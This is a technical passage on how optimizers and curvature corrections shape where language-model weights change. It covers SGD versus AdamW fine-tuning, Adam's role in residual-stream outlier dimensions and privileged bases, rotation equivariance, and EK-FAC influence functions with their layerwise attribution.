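The two versions of Qwen3-8B scored 69.5 and 70.0, yet one optimizer changed at least ten times as many weights as the other on any plausible count. The set of changed weights therefore doesn't show where the task had to be learned. SGD mostly changed weights whose gradients were large relative to the weights themselves. AdamW changed more of the small weights and more of those whose gradients kept the same sign, even if those gradients were tiny.

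Agreement between runs is weak evidence of where a network learns. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. But both runs started from the same weights, and the smallest of these change most easily in bfloat16, so the overlap would somewhat exceed chance even if the two runs' updates had unrelated directions.

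Zhu and colleagues argue instead that the pretrained model biases updates towards particular regions. They found that changed weights form stripes along the rows and columns of some matrices, and that the same stripes appear after training on different data. They argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation because the optimizer accumulates updates in 32 bits. This preserves small updates, but they may still not add up to a visible change by the end of training. The stripes are better evidence for their view, although rounding could also produce some striping in a matrix whose small weights cluster in certain rows. Comparing the 32-bit master copies of the weights would remove the effect of rounding.

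SGD's much smaller set of changed weights doesn't establish where learning happens either. Similar benchmark scores don't show that the two models solve problems in the same way, and the random 5% of weights in the Fisher experiment produced most of the improvement without being chosen for any role in the task. A more informative test would be to copy AdamW's final values into the original model only for the weights that SGD also changed, then measure the score. If most of the improvement appeared, AdamW's other changes would be largely unnecessary for it. If little appeared, the two optimizers would have reached similar scores through different weights.

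## The residual stream: how Adam aligns features with coordinates

In the reinforcement learning experiments, SGD and AdamW reached similar scores by changing different weights. The optimizer can also affect how a network represents its features. Language models trained with Adam tend to have a few coordinates with far larger activations than the rest, although nothing in the basic mathematics of a transformer makes those coordinates special. Most of the evidence points to Adam as a major cause. If that is right, a raw gradient from such a model also reflects the optimizer, because the gradient depends on weights that the optimizer shaped.

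### Coordinates that should mean nothing

A layer reads the residual stream, the running sum of earlier layers' outputs, by multiplying each token's row of numbers $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Now choose a rotation $R$, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Because $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix,

$$xW = (xR)(R^{\top}W)$$

We can therefore rotate the stream without changing what the model computes, as long as we also adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones. We have no reason to expect a feature to lie along a coordinate rather than in any other direction. If features line up with the coordinates anyway, researchers say the stream has a privileged basis.

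Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined this in a language model with 200 million weights. Tim Dettmers had reported that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it ever exceeded 6 in absolute value on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280. If features lay in random directions, even a very large feature would contribute only about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3%, of its size to each coordinate.

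To avoid relying on a threshold, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For an activation vector with $d$ coordinates and mean $\bar x$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and a sum of features in random directions behaves the same way, so without a privileged basis the average kurtosis should be about 3. A single outlier changes it a great deal. If 1,279 coordinates are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. (Some papers subtract 3 and report the "excess" kurtosis.)

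The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation, which confirms that the heavy tails are specific to the original coordinates. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because the features themselves can have normally distributed activations. It also doesn't rule out a very large feature, because a rotation spreads that feature over all the coordinates without making it smaller.

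### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Something must break the symmetry between directions. One candidate is LayerNorm, which standardizes the stream before it enters a layer. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that skips the subtraction and uses one learned scale for the whole vector, so it works the same way after any rotation. The new model performed as well as the old one, but its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

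Rounding could also explain the alignment. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The modified normalization let Elhage and colleagues test this by rotating a trained model and measuring the change in its loss. The changes were tiny compared with the baseline loss of about 3.02, and smaller than the differences between random seeds.

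Rounding could still matter during training, so the researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and the inverse rotation when it writes back. The layers therefore share a set of coordinates that differs from the stream's. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write has a different rotation. Both models performed essentially as well as the baseline.

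| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | far above 3 | the same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as the baseline |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

The outliers followed the layers' coordinates, which are also the coordinates of the weight matrices. They almost disappeared with independent rotations, which make the seventh coordinate of one layer an unrelated direction for the next. Large values seem to build up in a coordinate only when many layers write to it.

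These results made Adam the leading candidate for the cause, because it rescales every weight separately and was the strongest remaining coordinate-dependent part of the set-up. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. An argument by elimination can rule out only the causes that someone has thought of, and they reported no model trained with a different optimizer.

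### Gradient descent commutes with rotation

SGD is rotation-equivariant: as noted earlier, rotating the axes simply rotates its whole path. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove this in a few lines. Write the weights as a column $w$ with gradient $g$, and let $u = Rw$ be the rotated weights. The same network now has the loss $\tilde L(u) = L(R^{\top}u)$, and the chain rule gives its gradient as $Rg$. One step of gradient descent is then

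$$u - \eta Rg = R(w - \eta g)$$

This is the rotated version of the ordinary step, and the same argument applies to every step of the run. Momentum preserves the property because a weighted sum of rotated gradients equals the rotation of the weighted sum of the original gradients. AdamW's weight decay also preserves it because it multiplies all the weights by the same number.

Adam's second moment does break it. Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries of $Rg$ gives a different result from squaring the entries of $g$ and then rotating. Suppose two weights have the gradient (2, 1), and ignore $\epsilon$. Adam's first step uses only the signs, so it is (−1, −1) per unit of learning rate. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (0.71, 2.12), for which Adam's first step is again (−1, −1). Rotated back to the original coordinates, that step is (−1.41, 0) rather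 than (−1, −1).

| Optimizer | Step in the original coordinates | Step taken in rotated coordinates, then rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Adam, first step | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

So on the same data and the same function, Adam either moves both weights equally or moves only the first.

The only rotations and reflections that make no difference to Adam are those that just reorder the weights or flip their signs. Adam therefore treats the coordinate directions differently from other directions, but doesn't favor any one of them. Which coordinates become outliers presumably depends on the random starting weights, the architecture and the data.

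The proof shows that Adam can produce a privileged basis, but not that it does, or how. The mechanism is still unsettled.

### Training without Adam

Two researchers tested this by replacing Adam with SGD plus momentum, which commutes with rotations, in a 12-million-weight transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make models easier to compress, includes this result in its evidence that the extreme size of outliers is mostly a product of optimization.

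The two models were compared at the same loss, so the SGD model didn't lack outliers merely because it had learned less. It also trained for more steps, which gave outliers more time to form. SGD used momentum too, so momentum alone can't be the cause. But one small model trained on very simple text can't establish what happens in large ones, and the two researchers go too far in claiming to have shown the cause conclusively. Changing the optimizer was enough to prevent outliers in that set-up. The experiment doesn't show whether Adam is enough to produce them in any transformer, or whether something else could produce them without Adam.

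Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, provide evidence from larger models. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million weights and found the following kurtosis values:

| | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | SGD: 3.2 | SGD with momentum: 5.0 |
| With rescaling | RMSProp: 70.5 | Adam: 140.0 |

Rescaling has by far the largest effect, and momentum appears to add to it. SGD with momentum reached a slightly lower prediction error than Adam, but only after training eight times as long.

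Their most informative experiment used OrthoAdam, an optimizer that keeps Adam's averages and rescaling but changes the coordinates. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. With the same architecture as in the table, kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0 and performance hardly changed. Adam's rescaling therefore produces outliers when it acts in the same coordinates as the network's weights, but isn't harmful in itself.

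Kaul and colleagues had already changed the architecture in these runs, however. In a standard transformer, the attention weights that a token gives to earlier tokens must add up to one. A part of the model that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere, and it usually chooses the first token. Their modified attention allows the total to be less than one. Separate measurements of the first token and all later tokens, again in GPT-2 models with 130 million weights, show that the optimizer and the attention rule affect different outliers:

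| Optimizer and attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam, modified | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam, standard | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam, modified | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Outliers on later tokens mostly disappeared when the optimizer changed, regardless of the attention rule. Outliers on the first token disappeared only when the optimizer and the attention rule both changed. Changing both also reduced outliers in a model with 1.4 billion weights, where kurtosis on later tokens fell from 352 to 3.0.

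Normalization matters as well. OrthoAdam removes Adam's dependence on the coordinates, but when Kaul and colleagues used it with a normalization layer that has a separate learned scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose again, to between 188 and 381. Elhage and colleagues found that removing those scales while keeping Adam did not help either. Both results make sense if either Adam or the separate scales can produce outliers, since each experiment left one of these causes in place.

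He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reach a similar view with different experiments. They used SOAP, which runs AdamW in coordinates that it learns from the gradients during training. These coordinates are an eigenbasis related to the one in EK-FAC. Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so the values are not comparable with those above. In a standard model with 125 million weights, kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. Raising AdamW's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, which weakens the rescaling of weights with small gradients, lowered it only to 43.6. But removing the normalization layers, with some changes to keep training stable, lowered it to 12.0 even with AdamW. They attribute extreme outliers to the interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that rescale each weight separately.

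In the largest-scale experiment, reported in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. They measured an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. They used Muon, which replaces Adam's step for a weight matrix with the momentum matrix after setting all its nonzero singular values to one. They also changed the normalization and added a learned projection to the embeddings, so we can't tell how much each change, including the optimizer, contributed.

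*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues instead that transformers need outliers to rescale other activations during training. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues trained just as well without heavy tails in the stream, so transformers don't seem to need outliers that line up with coordinates. They may still need a few very large features, because kurtosis can't detect a large feature spread over many coordinates. Both accounts could therefore be correct. The architecture might need large features, and Adam might help to place them on single coordinates.

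### Different solutions from equivalent starting weights

Outliers are a visible sign of Adam's dependence on coordinates, but the dependence can also change what a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied models in which the loss depends on two weight matrices $U$ and $V$ only through the product $UV^{\top}$. Rotating both by the same matrix $Q$ leaves the product unchanged:

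$$(UQ)(VQ)^{\top} = UQQ^{\top}V^{\top} = UV^{\top}$$

An optimizer that respects this symmetry must produce the same product from either starting point. Singh shows that gradient descent, Muon, another matrix-based optimizer called Shampoo, and a version of Adam with one second moment shared by all weights do so. Adam, RMSProp, Adafactor, Lion and sign descent with momentum do not. (For optimizers defined as steepest descent, it is enough to check that the rotation leaves the measure of distance unchanged.)

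Singh measured the effect by training a model to find a 40 by 40 matrix from fewer than a third as many measurements as the matrix has entries, so that many different matrices would fit the data. Across twelve such problems with four random rotations each, rotating the starting weights changed the matrix that Adam found by 0.332 of its size on average (range 0.276 to 0.402). The matrix that gradient descent found changed only by rounding error. As a control, Singh reordered the starting weights and flipped some of their signs. This moved the weights as far as the rotations had, but Adam still found the same matrix.

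Every run fitted the measurements. Rotation changed which solution Adam found but not, on average, how accurately that solution recovered the true matrix. Adam was less accurate than gradient descent, but its dependence on coordinates explains only part of this. When Singh changed Adam just enough to respect the symmetry, while still rescaling rows by different amounts, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.461. With one second moment shared by all the weights, the error fell to 0.201.

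The same symmetry exists inside attention, where the scores between tokens depend only on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Both transformers in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had rotated query and key matrices. With SGD, they kept computing the same function up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and their query–key products differed by 56% at the end.

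Despite this difference in weights, Singh's Adam-trained pairs behaved similarly, with almost the same loss on text. Averaging the weights of a pair, after undoing the rotation as far as possible, raised the loss by only 0.052, compared with 1.72 for models with unrelated starting weights. When Singh fine-tuned rotated and unrotated copies of the public GPT-2 model, averaging them didn't raise the loss. The experiments are small, and they give little reason to expect that the choice of coordinates matters as much in a short fine-tuning run as in training from scratch.

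In some problems the coordinates do affect how well Adam learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, 2025) trained a network with one hidden layer to separate two classes of points in a plane. One class forms two clouds, one above the other, and the other class forms a single cloud to their left, so the best boundary is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight line, while Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best one. With the data rotated by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, and a worse one than gradient descent's.

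Their proof covers sign descent, a simplified version of Adam without averages. When both derivatives for a neuron's two input weights are nonzero, sign descent changes the weights by equal amounts, so it steps along a diagonal of the coordinate system however the data are arranged. In the theorem, the line that sign descent learns from the rotated data is also a diagonal. Experiments with Adam gave similar results. Choosing new coordinates from the gradients before training restored the bent boundary at every angle they tried.

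Maes and colleagues found that ordinary models also train more slowly when Adam runs in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotations that mixed all the weights of a network slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for an image transformer. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did not slow training. This may be why Elhage and colleagues saw almost no loss of performance when they rotated the residual stream, since that rotation never mixes weights from different layers.

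### The optimizer's trace in later gradients

A raw gradient depends on the weights at which we evaluate it, and in a trained model those weights are the product of every earlier optimizer step. The raw gradient of a trained model therefore reflects the optimizer's past effects, although it excludes what the optimizer would do next.

Outlier dimensions show how this can affect a map of where a concept lies. In a layer that reads the residual stream, the weight from input $a$ to output $b$ has the gradient $x_a\delta_b$ for a single token. Take the earlier example of 1,280 coordinates, one of which is 20 while the others have a standard deviation of 1. The weights that read the outlier then contain about $400/1679$, or 24%, of the squared length of the layer's gradient for that token, compared with 0.08% if all coordinates had equal shares. The calculation doesn't involve $\delta$, so the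 result is the same for every concept and every loss. (If the normalization layer has a separate scale for each coordinate, it could shrink or enlarge the outlier before the layer reads it.)

In the GRADIEND study of German articles, the lists of top weights for unrelated articles still overlapped by 39%. Outlier dimensions would produce that kind of overlap and may help explain it, but nobody appears to have checked whether they caused it here.

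Adam's next step would probably show less of this concentration, because Adam scales down updates to weights that have had large gradients. The raw gradient can therefore show the effects of Adam's past steps more clearly than Adam's next step does.

Maes and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They trained one GPT-2 model with Adam in the usual coordinates and another with Adam in randomly rotated ones, then computed raw gradients for both on 1,000 batches. In the usual coordinates, the largest gradient entry was 0.883 for the first model and 0.220 for the second. Part of this difference could come from the overall length of the gradients, so we can divide each value by the model's largest entry after a random rotation, which was 0.015 for the first and 0.009 for the second. The ratios are about 59 and 24, so the first model's gradients still seem more concentrated in single weights.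 The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two models and the second had trained more slowly.

A researcher can test how much a finding depends on the coordinates by rotating the trained model's residual stream. This leaves the model's function unchanged if the learned scales of the normalization layers are first absorbed into the neighbouring weights. The gradient of a matrix that reads the stream rotates with it and keeps its length, so that matrix's share of the total gradient stays the same, but a concentration in one coordinate would disappear. The original finding would still be true of the trained model, which has large activations in that coordinate, and anyone who wants to edit or compress the model needs to know about them. But the finding doesn't show that the concept had to be in that coordinate. Rotating the trained model also can't remove the optimizer's influence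 altogether, since Singh's results show that Adam can reach a different function from an equivalent start.

Newer models may not show the same effects of Adam. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining. Muon commutes with rotations, so it should not favour individual coordinates in the matrices it trains. However, it normally trains only the hidden-layer matrices, and normalization layers can still produce outliers. Muon's steps also differ from gradient descent's because they give every singular direction of the momentum equal size. A raw gradient from one of these models would reflect past training with Muon instead of Adam, so differences between its gradient map and an older model's could come from the optimizers as well as from what the models learned.

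## EK-FAC influence functions: what a curvature correction moves

Influence functions correct the raw gradient using the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, whereas the alternatives so far have come from optimizers. An influence function estimates how the weights, and the model's behaviour, would shift if one training example counted slightly more. Hampel introduced the technique to statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues extended it to language models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating the curvature with EK-FAC. Their scores split into one part per layer, so they could also study which layers carry a training text's influence.

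### Dividing by the curvature

Let $J(w)$ be the average loss over the training data, and suppose training has reached its minimum. Now add one example's loss $L_m$ with a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum $w(\varepsilon)$ the total gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(w(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L_m(w(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

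$$H\,\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} + g_m = 0, \qquad \frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}g_m$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ and $g_m$ is the example's raw gradient. In a dataset of $N$ examples, adding a second copy corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/N$ and removing the example to $\varepsilon = -1/N$.

The case of a single weight shows why the curvature is in the denominator. Near the minimum, the loss on the other data is about $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature and $w$ is the weight's displacement from the minimum. The example pushes the weight with a force $g$, and the other data push back with a force $hw$, so the two balance at $w = g/h$. The same push therefore moves the weight farther when the curvature is smaller.

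Multiplying the shift by the gradient $q$ of a readout gives the example's influence on that readout, $-q^{\top}H^{-1}g_m$. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a completion given a prompt as the readout. This has the same form as the contributions discussed at the start, with a hypothetical shift in place of an optimizer step. It also doesn't depend on the units of the weights. When we stored a weight as $u = 100\,w_1$, the product of two raw gradients became 10,000 times smaller. The curvature with respect to $u$ is 10,000 times smaller too, so dividing by it restores the original value.

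Large networks break the assumptions of this derivation. Many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so $H$ can have zero or negative eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate the solution to a more local problem, which Bae and others had proposed in 2022. It starts from the trained weights, wherever training left them, and lowers the loss on the added example. It also penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data and, with strength $\lambda$, the squared distance from the starting weights. To first order, the shift is proportional to

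$$-(G+\lambda I)^{-1} g_m$$

Here $G$ is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which for language models equals the Fisher matrix and has no negative eigenvalues. The constant $\lambda$, called damping, is added to every curvature and prevents division by zero. (It is a fixed number in the units of the weights, so it brings back some dependence on those units.)

Grosse and colleagues warn that because the method is so local, it will probably miss global changes, such as the formation of complex circuits or the reorganization during grokking. They also did not test how well the local problem represents what happens in training.

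### Building EK-FAC

The block of $G$ for one 1,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 16 trillion entries. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, avoids computing this block by using the structure of the gradient. For one token, the gradient matrix is $x^{\top}\delta$, the product of the layer's input activations and its output gradient, so we can collect statistics on $x$ and $\delta$ separately.

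The first step is to run training texts through the model, sample a label at each position from the model's predictions, and backpropagate from those labels. The inputs remain the real text. This estimates the Fisher matrix rather than the empirical one, which addresses Kunstner and colleagues' objection. The gradient $g_m$ of the example under study still uses its true labels.

Next, K-FAC averages two small matrices for each layer:

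$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[x^{\top}x\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{\top}\delta\right]$$

The matrix $A$ shows which inputs are large and which vary together, and $S$ does the same for the output gradients. K-FAC approximates the layer's block of $G$ by the Kronecker product of $A$ and $S$, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Applying the inverse of this product to a gradient matrix $V$ takes only two matrix multiplications, $A^{-1}VS^{-1}$.

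The approximation would be exact if activations and output gradients were independent. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and its activation $x$ and output gradient $\delta$ are each 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Both have an average square of 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 4, regardless of how often they are nonzero together. The true value is 8 if they are always nonzero together and 0 if they never are.

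EK-FAC, which George and others introduced in 2018, corrects this kind of error. Write $A = Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^{\top}$ and $S = Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^{\top}$, where the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $A$ is a pattern of inputs and an eigenvector of $S$ is a pattern of outputs, and each pair of patterns defines one direction in the layer's weight space. K-FAC takes the product of the two eigenvalues as the curvature in that direction. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature again, as the mean squared size of the sampled gradients $\hat V$ along each one:

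$$\Lambda_{ab} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_A^{\top}\hat V Q_S\right)_{ab}^2\right]$$

To correct a gradient, we rotate it into these directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus damping, and rotate back:

$$Q_A\left[\frac{\left(Q_A^{\top}VQ_S\right)_{ab}}{\Lambda_{ab}+\lambda}\right]Q_S^{\top}$$

Measuring the curvature again is especially useful for text, because a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens. In the 512-token texts that Grosse and colleagues used, if the tokens' gradients in some direction are independent with mean zero, the mean square of their sum is 512 times that of one token, compared with $512^2$ times if they are identical. They expect directions related to grammar to be closer to the first case and those related to a text's overall topic to be closer to the second. They computed $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then used the full sums to compute $\Lambda$.

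For the 1,000 by 4,000 matrix, $Q_A$, $Q_S$ and $\Lambda$ together contain 21 million numbers, about five times as many as the matrix itself. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each layer's curvature into smaller blocks and ignoring the links between them. For simplicity, they computed influence only through the MLP weights and treated attention and embeddings as fixed.

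EK-FAC uses the same directions as K-FAC, so it ignores any remaining curvature that connects one direction to another within a layer. It also treats all curvature between different layers as zero.

### One gradient, several locations

The choice of correction can completely change where a gradient seems to lie. Suppose a gradient has entries (10, 1) along two EK-FAC directions with curvatures 100 and 1:

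| Treatment | Result | First direction's location share |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw gradient) | (10, 1) | 99% |
| Division by root curvature | (1, 1) | 50% |
| Division by curvature plus damping of 1 | (0.099, 0.5) | 4% |
| Division by curvature alone | (0.1, 1) | 1% |

An idealized Adam would give the second row if its axes were the EK-FAC directions and its second moments equalled the curvatures. EK-FAC measures curvature as a mean squared gradient, so the gradient entries in this example, 10 and 1, are the typical sizes in these two directions. Dividing each entry by the square root of the curvature expresses it as a multiple of its typical size, so the two come out equal.

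The location share after an EK-FAC correction also depends heavily on the damping. Raising the damping from 1 to 10 brings the first direction's share to 50%, and raising it to 1,000 brings the share back to 99%, because the damping then dominates both denominators. Grosse and colleagues set damping to a tenth of a layer's average curvature, which here would be 5.05 and would give a share of 25%.

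We can understand these answers as different lengths of training. Suppose the weights start at the old minimum, and plain gradient descent adjusts them to the extra example. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the distance moved in a direction with gradient $g$ and curvature $h$ is

$$\frac{g}{h}\left(1-(1-\eta h)^T\right)$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first direction contains 99% of the shift's squared length after one step, 52% after ten steps, 2% after 100, and 1% in the long run. Its share falls because the parameters settle almost immediately along this steep direction but keep moving along the flat one. So the raw gradient describes the start of the shift, and the gradient corrected by the inverse curvature describes its end. Damping has a similar effect to stopping early.

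A direction with a small location share can still have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose the readout's gradient is also (10, 1). With damping of 1, the first direction contains 4% of the shift's squared length but contributes $10\times0.099 = 0.99$ to the change in the readout, while the second contributes $1\times0.5 = 0.5$. The first direction therefore accounts for 66% of the influence.

### When Adam resembles a curvature correction

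Adam and EK-FAC both divide gradients by statistics of squared gradients, so it is tempting to treat one as a substitute for the other. They differ in several ways:

| | Adam | EK-FAC influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Individual weights | Eigenvectors for each layer |
| Divisor | Root second moment | Curvature plus damping |
| Labels for the statistics | From the training data | Sampled from the model |
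| Where the statistics come from | Batches over many recent steps | Separate texts at one set of weights |

Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, studied when the first two differences matter. They compared Adam with dividing the gradient by the Gauss–Newton curvature or its square root, using both individual weights and curvature eigenvectors as axes.

Batch size turns out to be important. If single-example gradients along some axis have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared gradient of a batch of $B$ examples is

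$$\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

When each batch is the whole dataset, only $\mu^2$ remains. Adam then divides the gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign and gives no direct information about curvature. With one example per batch, the variance is often the larger term, and it can reflect the curvature.

Liu and colleagues prove that it does in linear regression with normally distributed inputs, noise-free labels and one example per batch. If $\ell$ is the loss and $h_i$ is the curvature along axis $i$, the mean squared gradient is

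$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_i^2\right] = 2\ell h_i + 2\mu_i^2, \qquad \mu_i^2 \le 2\ell h_i$$

It therefore lies between $2\ell h_i$ and $6\ell h_i$. Since $\ell$ is the same for every axis, Adam's divisor is proportional to the square root of the curvature up to a factor of at most $\sqrt3$, about 1.7. In this special case, the empirical Fisher matrix carries useful information about curvature, despite Kunstner and colleagues' general objection.

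For the gradient (10, 1) with curvatures 100 and 1, the loss is 1 and the root second moments are 20 and 2. Adam's step is then proportional to (0.5, 0.5), so the first direction has 50% of its squared length, as in the idealized version. Full-batch Adam also gives 50%, as it does for any gradient with two nonzero entries, because it keeps only their signs. The two versions of Adam agree here only because this gradient is proportional to the root curvatures. The gradient (10, 5) separates them:

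| Treatment of (10, 5) | First direction's location share |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Full-batch Adam | 50% |
| Adam with one example per batch | 10% |
| Division by root curvature | 4% |
| Division by curvature plus damping of 1 | 0.2% |

So even under the most favourable conditions, Adam approximates division by the root curvature, whereas an influence function divides by the curvature itself.

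The choice of axes can matter even more. Suppose the network's actual weights lie at 45 degrees to the two eigenvectors. The gradient (10, 1) then has entries of about 6.4 and 7.8, and the curvature along each weight is 50.5. Dividing both entries by the same number doesn't change the gradient's direction, so the first eigenvector still accounts for 99% of the squared length. Liu and colleagues use a similar problem to show that a diagonal Gauss–Newton correction with the wrong axes can be no better than gradient descent. Adam's updates may therefore indicate a very different location for learning than EK-FAC does, even if Adam closely matches the root curvature along each weight.

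Liu and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on four tasks, including image classification, with Adam's momentum switched off. With small batches, Adam and the root-curvature method trained at almost the same rate, whichever axes they used. But similar training curves don't show that the two methods changed the same weights, as the reinforcement learning experiments with SGD and AdamW showed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the match may extend to large-scale training because gradient noise tends to grow relative to the average gradient as training progresses. They have not tested this, and the large batches used for language models would reduce the noise.

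An influence function wouldn't be a record of training even if the two divisors matched exactly. It uses the final weights, the data and the damping, but not how training reached those weights. If SGD and AdamW reached exactly the same weights, every influence score would be identical, even if the network had learned from an example at different times and in different layers in the two runs. EK-FAC estimates how the weights would move if the example counted more from now on. To find where the network learned from the example under AdamW, we would need the updates AdamW made during training.

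### Which layers carry influence

Because EK-FAC ignores links between layers, an influence score is a sum with one term per layer. If $q_l$ and $g_l$ are the parts of the readout's gradient and the example's gradient in layer $l$, the score is

$$-\sum_l q_l^{\top}\left(G_l+\lambda_l I\right)^{-1}g_l$$

Grosse and colleagues calculated these terms for 50 queries to a model with 52 billion weights, using the 500 most influential texts they found for each. When they averaged over all 25,000 pairs of query and text, they found influence spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest. Individual queries were less even:

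| Type of query | Layers with the most influence |
|---|---|
| Famous quotations, such as the first line of *Anna Karenina* | Upper |
| Simple factual completions | Upper |
| Mathematics, programming and translation | Middle |
| Role-playing conversations | Middle, with some in the lower and upper layers |

A model with 810 million weights showed roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

Grosse and colleagues also searched for the most influential texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. One query asked the model to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The top texts for the lower and upper layers both contained that phrase. The top text for the middle layers lacked it but discussed other economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit. They conclude that the middle layers handle more abstract generalization,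 while the lower and upper layers stay closer to the exact words. This comparison rests on reading a small number of texts, and the models are now several years old.

The even average is weaker evidence than it seems, since the method itself removes differences in scale between layers. Suppose all the gradients in one layer were 10 times larger. Its curvatures would be 100 times larger, and so would its damping, because Grosse and colleagues set damping relative to each layer's average curvature. The effect on the layer's contribution to a readout depends on the vector we use:

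| Change in the weights | Contribution of a layer with gradients 10 times larger |
|---|---|
| Step along the raw gradient | 100 times larger |
| Adam step, with negligible $\epsilon$ | 10 times larger |
| EK-FAC shift with relative damping | Unchanged |

A layer could therefore dominate the raw gradient and account for most of what the network learns about a concept under Adam, while EK-FAC assigns it no more influence than any other layer. Differences between queries are more informative, because the same curvature and damping apply to every query and can't by themselves explain why quotations and programming problems involve different layers.

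The links that EK-FAC ignores could still distort the comparison. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, explain that the link between two layers measures how similarly they change the model's outputs. Imagine two layers with one weight each, both with a curvature of 1, and a link of 0.8 between them. A training example pushes the weights by (1, 0.5), and the readout rises equally with either weight. Ignoring the link gives a shift of (1, 0.5), so the first layer supplies two-thirds of the influence. Including it gives

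$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.67\\ -0.83\end{pmatrix}$$

The second layer now moves in the opposite direction and lowers the readout, because the first layer's movement has changed the outputs so much that the second must partly undo it. Links like this are plausible in a transformer because its layers all write to the same residual stream. Theoretical work that Hong and colleagues review suggests that links between parts of a network weaken as the number of possible outputs grows, which would help with language models because they have large vocabularies. But those results cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

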